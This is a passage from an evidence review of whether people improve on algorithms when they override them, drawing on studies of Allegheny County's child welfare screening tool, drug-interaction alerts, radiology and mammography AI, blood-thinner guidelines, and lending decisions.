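The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). Staff saw only the highest score that any child in the family received on either prediction. If one child scored 1 for a new report and 15 for foster care, and a sibling scored 10 and 3, staff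 saw 15. Later versions predict only foster care.

The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm. But the tool actually predicts an official decision, which can differ from harm because a court may leave a child in a dangerous home or remove one who would have been safe.

Most scores come without a recommendation. The main exception is the high-risk protocol, which makes investigation the default for the highest scores. In the first version, a foster care score of 18 or more for any child produced a "mandatory" flag. A supervisor could still decide against investigating, but had to document the reasons. The investigators who visit families don't see the score (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

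### How often staff overrode the flag

Two papers with nearly the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examine the software fault. The first is by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020). The second, a later working paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, uses a different selection of reports. These papers and Cheng and colleagues' study give several rates at which staff departed from the tool.

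| Departure | Rate | Denominator | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation despite a displayed flag (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | 34% | Reports displayed with a flag | Aug 2016 – Dec 2017 |
| No investigation although the correct score called for a flag (Fogliato and colleagues) | 23% | 2,849 reports | Aug 2016 – Dec 2017 |
| No investigation although the correct score called for a flag (Cheng and colleagues) | 21% | 15,182 children | Aug 2016 – May 2018 |
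| Any departure from a cutoff of 15 (Cheng and colleagues) | 36% | 47,746 Black and white children | Aug 2016 – May 2018 |

Only the first row is strictly an override rate. The next two rows include many reports that should have had a flag but did not, so screeners had nothing to override. In the last row, the researchers themselves chose the cutoff of 15, because the tool's "high risk" band began there.

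Even the lowest of these rates is far above the 0.58% of profiles that Polish counsellors changed, although Allegheny supervisors, like the counsellors, had to give reasons for overrides. But all four rates are for the version of the tool that the county replaced in November 2018.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

When the software looked up a family's history, it sometimes returned a zero where the records contained something else. Researchers treated the score the same model later produced from the proper records as correct, and compared it with the score staff had seen. A few differences had causes other than this fault, such as new information about who the alleged perpetrator was.

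Fogliato and colleagues examined 10,946 reports. The displayed score was correct in 2,458 (22%), too low in 5,836 (53%) and too high in 2,652 (24%). Most errors were small, but 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag did not get one, and 41 others were wrongly flagged. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that the fault affected only "a small fraction of referrals", which is hard to reconcile with these counts unless they mean only large errors.

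Staff often compensated for scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% in the second. The investigators had not seen the scores, so this is fairly independent evidence that the screeners had picked out families with greater needs. Missing flags also made little difference in the later paper, where staff investigated about 77% of the reports that should have had a flag, whether or not the screen displayed it.

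The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that staff chose not to investigate, overriding the algorithm, in 34% of all flagged reports and 43% of those flagged by mistake. But mistaken flags were rare. The later paper counts 41, and with that many reports a rate of 43% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. The later paper also finds signs that mistaken flags led to some unnecessary investigations.

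#### What staff could see

The fault corrupted the inputs to the score, but staff could still open the correct records. They also knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use. Many had screened calls for years without a score, so they knew how to read a family's file. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after 2016 would have done as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) studies how experience affects agreement with the score.

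The tool did not explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, because they would have seen zeros where there should have been a history. The list might also have made matters worse by giving staff a reason not to open the records.

Staff could have made these decisions without noticing that any score was wrong. Screeners formed a recommendation before running the tool, and someone who pays little attention to scores will appear to resist the wrong ones. Before the tool existed, staff already investigated 65% of the reports it would have flagged. They didn't ignore the tool, though, because after its launch that share rose to 77%, while the share of other reports they investigated fell from 61% to 49%.

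The fault also did not affect reports at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed in other ways that staff could see. "Wrong" here means different from what the model should have produced, so the episode is weak evidence on whether staff can spot a correctly calculated score that predicts badly.

### Overriding a correct score

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. One screener wanted to close a report about a family with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing. The score may still have been a good prediction. In another case, a mother of four had a middling score of 11. The screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, a recent truancy case and serious dental problems, and said that one or two of these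 would not have been enough.

Staff also thought the tool overestimated the risk in families who used public services. The county's data includes public mental health care but not therapy that families pay for privately.

These are sensible reasons, but nobody has shown that acting on them made decisions more accurate overall. Cheng and colleagues reported that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while staff were right for 46.5%. Using a corrected dataset that the county sent in April 2022, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) revised these figures to 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. They concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate.

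Better data might not settle the question either. The study counts an investigation as right if the child later entered foster care or was reported again, but investigating a family can itself lead to foster care or prevent another report. Staff were also thinking about the child's immediate safety, while the tool predicted outcomes two years ahead.

### Three comparisons of Black and white families

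The studies of race appear to contradict each other, largely because they compare different things. One finds that staff reduced the tool's racial gap, another that the tool left the existing gap unchanged, and a third that the tool narrowed the existing gap.

The table shows the racial gap in investigation rates, in percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues compare reports involving a Black child with all other reports, while the other two studies compare Black children with white children.

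| Study | Before the tool | Tool alone | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues, children, 2015–2018 | 7.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Fogliato and colleagues, reports, 2015–2017 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, reports, 2010–2019 | 10.9 | – | 7.6 |

The first two studies agree closely. Staff using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, but about the same gap as before they had it. Part of the 17.9 points reflects the chosen cutoff, which would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated 47%. When Fogliato and colleagues hold the overall investigation rate fixed, the tool's gap is still larger than the staff's.

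#### Why overrides shrink the tool's gap

Staff could have narrowed the racial gap in the tool's recommendations without special skill or concern for fairness, because even random overrides would narrow it. Suppose a tool recommends investigating 700 of 1,000 Black children and 500 of 1,000 white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. If staff reverse a third of its recommendations at random, they will investigate about 567 Black children and 500 white children, and the gap will fall to about 7 points.

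The overrides in Allegheny were not random, but they did not favour Black families either. In Cheng and colleagues' original data, staff declined to investigate 31% of the Black children whom the tool scored at 15 or more, and 35% of the white children. Below 15, they investigated 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children. Some of this is because Black children tended to have higher scores within each band. But Fogliato and colleagues found that staff were more likely to investigate reports involving Black children even after adjusting for the score and the type of allegation. A supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that the smaller racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome", though some screeners said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported.

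#### Did the tool narrow the gap that was there before?

Rittenhouse and colleagues compare 79,725 reports from before and after the launch and estimate that the gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. They recalculate every score with a later version of the model, so the software fault does not affect their scores.

Fogliato and colleagues found no change, but with their smaller sample they couldn't distinguish the change that Rittenhouse and colleagues found from no change at all. In one version of Fogliato and colleagues' analysis, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points for reports with a correct score and no flag, with a standard error of 3.8 points.

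The gap narrowed most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the tool made investigation the default. It fell by 6.0 points from 9.2, and the reduction lasted. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply at first but then partly returned. This suggests that following the high-risk protocol narrowed the gap more than overriding it did.

The tool gives Black children much higher scores on average, but it can still reduce the racial gap in staff decisions because its default is the same for all children with the same score. Before the tool was introduced, staff were about 6 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child with the same score and similar allegations. If staff follow the default more often, that difference shrinks.

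Part of the change came from finding more white children at high risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a case as missed if the county did not investigate the report and a child from it entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of reports involving white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. The gap between Black and white children in foster care placements within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or about half, but this estimate is only weakly significant. Its comparison group is abuse reports, which the county must always investigate.

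#### Reasons for caution

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped to build the tool and still work with the county. They also assume that nothing else changed the gap around the same time. They know of no related changes to screening, but *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which the county commissioned, lists several. For example, the county had required a home visit before the screening decision for families with a child under 7, then limited this rule to families with a child under 4. Such changes would bias the result only if they affected Black and white families differently.

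Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that decisions to investigate became more accurate at first, but that the gains faded, and faded faster for Black children. They later estimated, in an evaluation the county summarises in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), that the investigation gap shrank by 32%. That is close to the 2026 estimate but not statistically significant. *Better Together?* (2025) found in a Colorado experiment that access to a score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children.

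Families may differ in how much they need help, so a smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore compare children with the same potential for future maltreatment, and estimate that the gap fell from about 9–10 points to 6–7. They infer that potential from foster care placements, which may themselves be biased.

### The critics and the county

In April 2022, the Associated Press reported in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* that the tool on its own would have flagged 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for "mandatory" investigation. Erin Dalton, who directed the county's human services department, called the research on the tool acting alone a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff used it. The county also objected that the researchers had used old data, but their main findings on race held in a reanalysis.

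Some critics object to the data the tool uses. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former foster child who had worked as a therapist in the county's child welfare system, argued that even a perfect tool would reproduce the flaws in the records behind it. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the screeners, acknowledged that people who rely on public services get higher scores than middle-class white families who have less contact with them. Dalton defended the tool, saying that staff had to make some 14,000 to 16,000 decisions a year with very imperfect information and that the score was a check on their personal biases.

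Kath Xu, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked whether a tool costing over a million dollars was worthwhile if screeners disagreed with it and racial disparities stayed the same. At the time, the county had little evidence that it was. It gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the tool's developers that found "no statistically significant effect" on the racial gap in investigations. The 2026 study provides better evidence for the tool, although the gap remains.

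Parents in Allegheny County cannot point out that a score rests on a missing or mistaken record, because the county does not tell families their scores. They depend on the screener to notice the error. Robin Frank, a lawyer who defends parents in Pittsburgh, said that many do not know the tool exists. The county resisted when a judge demanded a score, and Dalton feared that disclosure would discourage parents from seeking help. Douglas County in Colorado, which used a similar tool, said it would give families their scores on request.

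The county's website still described the tool as in use in October 2026.

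## Do clinicians decide better when they depart from algorithms and guidelines?

Doctors override drug-safety alerts far more often than judges or child welfare screeners override their algorithms, and often with good reason. The evidence is more mixed on whether doctors decide better when they depart from diagnostic AI or treatment guidelines.

Medical outcomes are also easier to observe than bail outcomes, because a cancer that a radiologist misses is usually found later. A biopsy can show sooner whether a patient has cancer, but doctors order one only when they already suspect it. Selective labels therefore remain a problem, at least for the first few years.

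### Drug safety alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks it against the patient's other medicines and warns of possible interactions. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports that earlier studies found override rates between 49% and 96%. At the hospital studied in that paper, the rate was 65.3%, even though doctors needed a password from a pharmacist to override an alert.

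In one large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* attributes false alarms to software that checked for interactions over too long a period and did not account for facts about the patient, such as heart-rhythm measurements. Almost half the alerts concerned two types of blood thinner, and a patient who switches from one to the other can trigger an alert if the search period is too long.

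If the reviewed overrides were typical and the pharmacists caught every mistake, about 32,800 of the 33,900 overrides were harmless. A doctor with perfect judgement would then have overridden at least 85% of the alerts.

A lower override rate can occur alongside worse decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors and other prescribers there overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts from 2009 to 2011. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage.

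At those rates, clinicians inappropriately overrode about 19 of every 100 alerts in the Harvard practices and about 3 of every 100 in the teaching hospital. The real difference may be smaller, because the Harvard sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and the reviewers may have applied a stricter standard than the pharmacists. Both figures also rest on expert opinion rather than patient outcomes.

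Some overrides partly follow the alert's advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. In 60% of these overrides, the recorded reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended", though some doctors may have picked those reasons to dismiss the alert. A doctor may also appear to accept an alert by cancelling the order, then enter it again. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found many such cases, and counts an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

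### An experiment with radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability that each patient had various conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. For each reading, they saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI did not use. Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its advice changed their estimates.

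Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and when one exists, doctors order it for only some patients. The researchers therefore measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given a random pair of patients, one with a condition and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the condition 85% of the time. The best combination of its estimates and the radiologists' would have raised this to 88%, so the radiologists' estimates contained some information that the AI's did not.

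Seeing a patient's clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they put the probability of a condition close to zero, and reduced it when the probability was in the middle of the range.

#### How the gain disappears

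Agarwal and colleagues explain this result with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. It uses log odds, where the odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (change implied by the AI's estimate) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. An ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1 and count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses the same data and also finds that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

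Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray thinks the probability is 50%. The AI's estimate is 2%. If that were independent evidence, it should lower the radiologist's estimate to about 16%. If the radiologist gives it a weight of only 0.26, the estimate falls to 39%, and most of the useful information in the AI's estimate is lost.

Now suppose the AI's estimate is 30%. Because this is well above the 10% average, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their own estimate from 50% to 79% if they give the AI full weight, or to 59% if they give it a weight of 0.26. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's, so the radiologist's estimate should probably fall. Underweighting the AI makes the mistaken increase smaller, but the estimate still rises.

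The researchers grouped the readings by how someone who treats the AI as independent would respond to its advice. The table shows how that advice changed the error in each group. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, and it averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Predicted response to the AI | Share of readings | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
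| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by group size, the gain in the first row is 0.024 and the losses in the other two rows total 0.026. The losses therefore cancel out the large improvement in a quarter of the readings.

These results suggest that radiologists should depart from the AI when its prediction is uncertain and follow it when it rates a condition as very unlikely. Radiologists working alone were more accurate than the AI in the uncertain cases, but when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, it was more accurate alone than radiologists who had seen its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend giving most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. If a missed diagnosis would be very harmful, their best arrangement involves a radiologist in 51% of cases, usually without the AI.

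The AI was an academic model from 2019, and the radiologists prepared to use it with instructions and 50 example cases. Better training might correct both mistakes, and it would then be worth showing radiologists the AI's estimates far more often.

### Blood clots in the lungs

It is harder to tell whether overrides in working hospitals are right. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an AI used to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A large American health system introduced it at eight sites from August 2019, and the data run to August 2024.

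Radiologists rejected about 16% of the AI's positive findings and diagnosed a clot in about 2% of the scans where it had found none. Since the AI found no clot in nine scans out of ten, the two kinds of override were almost equally common, at 1.7% and 1.6% of all scans. After the AI was introduced, radiologists diagnosed clots in about the same share of scans as before, and patients' death rates barely changed.

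Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. In 54% of the later scans of patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot in the meantime, so the later scans can't establish whether the radiologist was right to override the AI.

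### Breast cancer screening

Germany's breast screening programme provides clearer evidence, because the AI software there recorded the radiologist's own opinion before showing a warning. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a group of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. For 260,739 women, at least one reader used the AI.

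The AI labelled 59% of these women's mammograms "normal" before anyone read them. Its "safety net" covered the most suspicious ones. If a radiologist marked one of these as unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning, highlighted the worrying area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

| | Accepted the AI's warning | Sent a "normal" mammogram for group review |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 1,077 of 2,233 warnings | 8,032 of 154,891 labelled normal |
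| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 38 | 1 |

Radiologists deferred to 48% of the warnings after first reaching the opposite conclusion. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues say the radiologists would otherwise have missed.

Overriding the "normal" label found far fewer cancers, 20 from 1,905 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the mammograms with that label, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, compared with 17.6% higher in practice, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Whether the extra cancers found justify the extra recalls depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against unnecessary tests and worry. Some of these decisions were also not true overrides. For more than half the women in the AI group, only one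 of the two readers used the AI, so the reader who flagged the mammogram may never have seen the label.

#### The warnings that radiologists rejected

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were right. If 5% of those women had cancer, the radiologists missed about 58 cancers that the AI had flagged. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years, when many missed cancers should have been diagnosed.

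Waiting won't resolve every case. Of the 204 cancers found through accepted warnings, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that sometimes never becomes dangerous. Once doctors have treated it, they can't find out whether it would have become dangerous.

PRAIM was also not a randomised trial. Some radiologists used the AI software mainly for mammograms with a "normal" label and switched to other software for the rest. After adjusting for this statistically, the researchers estimated detection rates of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Vara, which makes the software, is among the institutions behind the study.

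*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study published in 2026, had the long follow-up that PRAIM still lacks. It tested Google's AI on 115,973 past mammograms, using 39 months of later records. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, while the first human reader detected 43.7% and correctly cleared 95.2%. The AI also detected a quarter of the cancers that had appeared between screening rounds. No radiologist saw its results in this part of the study, so these figures don't measure how many of its warnings radiologists would have accepted.

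### Departing from a treatment guideline

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Blood thinners such as warfarin lower that risk but can cause dangerous bleeding. In 2006, American guidelines began to base decisions about prescribing them on a score called CHADS2, which has since been replaced by an expanded version. CHADS2 gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

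Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 113,000 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. They used the first mention of CHADS2 in each doctor's notes to identify when that doctor had started using it. After that point, doctors still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

The researchers used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much each patient would benefit from a blood thinner. Treating everyone would have prevented 409 strokes per 10,000 patients in the first year. Doctors treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of those strokes, about as many as if they had chosen patients at random.

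| Who gets treated, with the number of patients unchanged | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients | Compared with doctors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 202 | |
| Highest CHADS2 scores first | 230 | +14% |
| Greatest estimated benefit first | 247 | +22% |

(An earlier version, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), put the largest gain at 24%.)

The researchers also looked for signs that doctors knew something the score left out. Patients whom doctors were more likely to treat did not benefit more than the trial data predicted. Frailty, the risk of falls and many other recorded facts explained little of the doctors' choices.

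#### Doctors as patients

Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, measured how often patients in Sweden followed 63 medication guidelines. Patients without a doctor in the family followed them 54.4% of the time. For doctors and their close relatives, the rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than for otherwise similar patients. This suggests that ignorance is not the main reason doctors depart from guidelines, since if it were, they should follow them more closely when they or their families are the patients.

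The gap was larger for recommendations with weaker medical support, which suggests that some of these departures reflect informed judgement. But the study did not measure whether they improved health. Stanford's *For Doctors, Taking Medical Advice Is Sometimes a Hard Pill to Swallow* reports that two of the researchers had earlier found that people with a doctor in the family are healthier, though such families may have many other advantages.

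#### The estimate that depended on bleeding

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues have since changed their conclusion about strict adherence. In their 2025 slides for a revised paper, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, they report that following CHADS2 strictly could produce worse results than treating patients at random. The patients whom blood thinners protect most from stroke also tend to have the highest risk of bleeding, and the trials were too small to show whether the drugs cause more bleeding in those patients than in others.

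Suppose 100 older patients each have a 10% risk of serious bleeding without treatment, and 100 younger patients each have a 2% risk. Treatment would prevent six strokes in the older group and three in the younger. The table compares two assumptions about how many serious bleeds treatment causes. Under the first, it causes two per 100 patients in either group. Under the second, it multiplies each patient's existing risk by 1.4.

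| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented | 6 | 3 |
| Bleeds caused, if equal for everyone | 2 | 2 |
| Strokes prevented per bleed | 3 | 1.5 |
| Bleeds caused, if proportional to existing risk | 4 | 0.8 |
| Strokes prevented per bleed | 1.5 | 3.75 |

If the harm is equal, a doctor who treats the younger patients but not the older ones is making a mistake. If it is proportional, the same doctor gets more than twice as much protection for each bleed. In the researchers' simulations, no doctor chose patients better than CHADS2 under the first assumption, but more than 90% did under the second.

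Doctors did appear to weigh bleeding risk against the benefit of treatment, which CHADS2 does not do. They also varied widely in whom they treated, so averaging their choices might cancel out some individual mistakes. Chan's summary of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* reports that ranking patients by how likely doctors in general were to treat them worked better than strictly following the guidelines. That comparison judges each rule by its worse result under the two assumptions, because nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

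## Do loan officers and hiring managers do better than the score?

Loan officers can improve on a credit model when they have information about a borrower that isn't in the model, but their discretion tends to do harm when their pay depends on how much they lend. In hiring, managers who more often overrode a job test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner.

Credit overrides ought to be easier to judge than bail overrides, because a lender mainly wants its money back with interest and its accounts show whether that happened. But nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so selective labels are still a problem.

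### From a score to a loan

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on payments. The best-known American score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850 and predicts serious delinquency over the next 24 months, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a bank examiners' manual whose text dates from March 2007. Banks also score applications themselves, adding up points for things like income and time in a job. They then choose a cutoff based on how much risk they will accept. For business customers, a bank may use an internal rating, its own grade for the borrower, which sometimes includes the loan officer's opinion.

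Lenders call it a low-side override when an officer accepts an applicant who fails the cutoff, and a high-side override when the officer refuses one who passes. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* also counts changes to the interest rate or fees as overrides.

Some banks use two scores, each with its own cutoff. They accept applicants who pass both, refuse those who fail both, and treat the rest as a grey area. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applicants pass both, 250 fail both and 150 are in the grey area. If officers refuse 12 of the 600 and accept 30 of the 250, they make 42 overrides. That is 4.2% of all applicants, or 4.9% of the 850 with a clear recommendation. The low-side override rate, which is the share of applicants failing both cutoffs whom officers accept anyway, is 12%.

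The choice of denominator matters because American bank supervisors worry about high override rates. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) listed "excessive overrides" among the misuses its examiners had found in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). BankersOnline, a trade website, reported that OCC examiners were said to look for possible discrimination when a lender overrode more than 10% of scores. It added that this guideline was not in the written procedures, and it did not specify the denominator. The bank in the example would be well under 10% with one denominator and over it with another.

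Both the OCC and the FDIC also expect banks to track how overrides perform. Banks can do this for low-side overrides, where officers approve applicants who scored below the cutoff, because they made those loans. But it isn't obvious what to compare the results with. Suppose officers approve 100 applicants whose scores imply a 12% default rate, and 8% default. The officers chose applicants who were safer than their scores implied. But if the bank set its cutoff at a 6% risk of default, these loans are still riskier than it wanted.

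### Letting lenders adjust the model

The best experiment on discretion in lending concerns trade credit, which suppliers give when they let business customers pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with Credit2B, a company whose model scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line. They randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider, initially set to the recommended amount, which the suppliers could move up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw only the recommendation.

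Neither group had followed the model closely before the slider appeared. In November 2018, the amount lent differed from the recommended amount by about 51% on average in both groups. Over the next three months, that gap grew by 18 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider. Their total lending did not detectably change, so they seem to have re-ranked their customers. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

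Costello and colleagues report that customers of the suppliers with the slider then had a 13% larger fall in late payment than the control group. The improvement came mainly from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no clear difference for private firms with accounts. Suppliers had written comments about 18% of the customers for whom they departed a long way from the recommendation, against 6% of the others, which suggests that some suppliers were using private information.

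Late payment appears to have risen where several suppliers were competing for a customer, though the evidence is weak. The suppliers may have accepted the risk to win business. Orders grew 68% more among suppliers with the slider, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero. If the suppliers wanted extra sales, judging these overrides only by repayment would understate their value.

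The experiment has some weaknesses. It followed repayment for only two months, and Credit2B did not record how suppliers moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Some effects also look too large. For example, the estimated fall in loans sent to debt collectors was 0.6 percentage points, about equal to the treatment group's entire starting rate. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The control group could also depart from the model, so the experiment tests the effect of giving people more discretion rather than comparing people with a machine. These figures come from the October 2019 working paper, which Costello and colleagues published in revised form in 2020.

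### When officers approve what the AI would refuse

A Chinese small-business lender gives its officers much more freedom. Its AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them.

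That figure is a share of approved loans, so it is not an override rate. Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping records of refused applicants. If officers approved 609 applicants against the AI's advice and refused another 609 in line with it, they overrode half of its refusals, but if they refused 6,000 in line with it, they overrode only 9%.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions raised profit by an average of 0.21% of the amount lent, although they reduced it on about 43% of loans. The average is weak evidence of how well the officers judged risk, because they also lent more, with an average credit line of about CNY 162,000 compared with the AI's 127,000, and charged lower interest. If a borrower takes 160,000 at 14.5% from an officer instead of 127,000 at 16.4% under the AI's terms, a year's interest comes to about 23,200 instead of 20,800. The officer appears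 to have added 2,400, but any officer who lent more to a borrower who repaid would have done the same.

The calculation also cannot show whether officers were right to approve people whom the AI would have refused. It assumes that the company would otherwise have lent the money at the average rate to someone who repaid just as the real borrower did. It therefore leaves out any benefit of the AI avoiding a bad borrower. This may matter less here than elsewhere, because the company rarely loses the money it lends. Its collectors can pressure a borrower's relatives and business contacts, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy.

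The differences between loans are more informative. The table shows how the officer's estimated contribution to profit, in percentage points of the amount lent, varied with the circumstances.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Family might help to repay | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Officer's notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
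| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 |

The first three rows are examples of soft information, facts that are hard to turn into numbers, such as whether a son is likely to pay his father's debts. The next two suggest favouritism and pressure to approve. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers on defaults as well as the number of loans. After that, soft information about family support and business prospects added more to profit, and shared hometowns did less damage. But officers did even worse with borrowers who had other loans. Chen and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, because the AI is better at handling complicated finances, but officers may simply be bad at such cases.

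### A few well-chosen corrections

Another recent study suggests that officers help most when they override selectively. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Lu said in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that these evaluators did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were better. They could spot cases where the factors seemed to contradict each other. They refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

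In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang similarly found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made clearly better decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation of the machine's assessment. The combination also reduced gender bias, apparently because it made evaluators think again.

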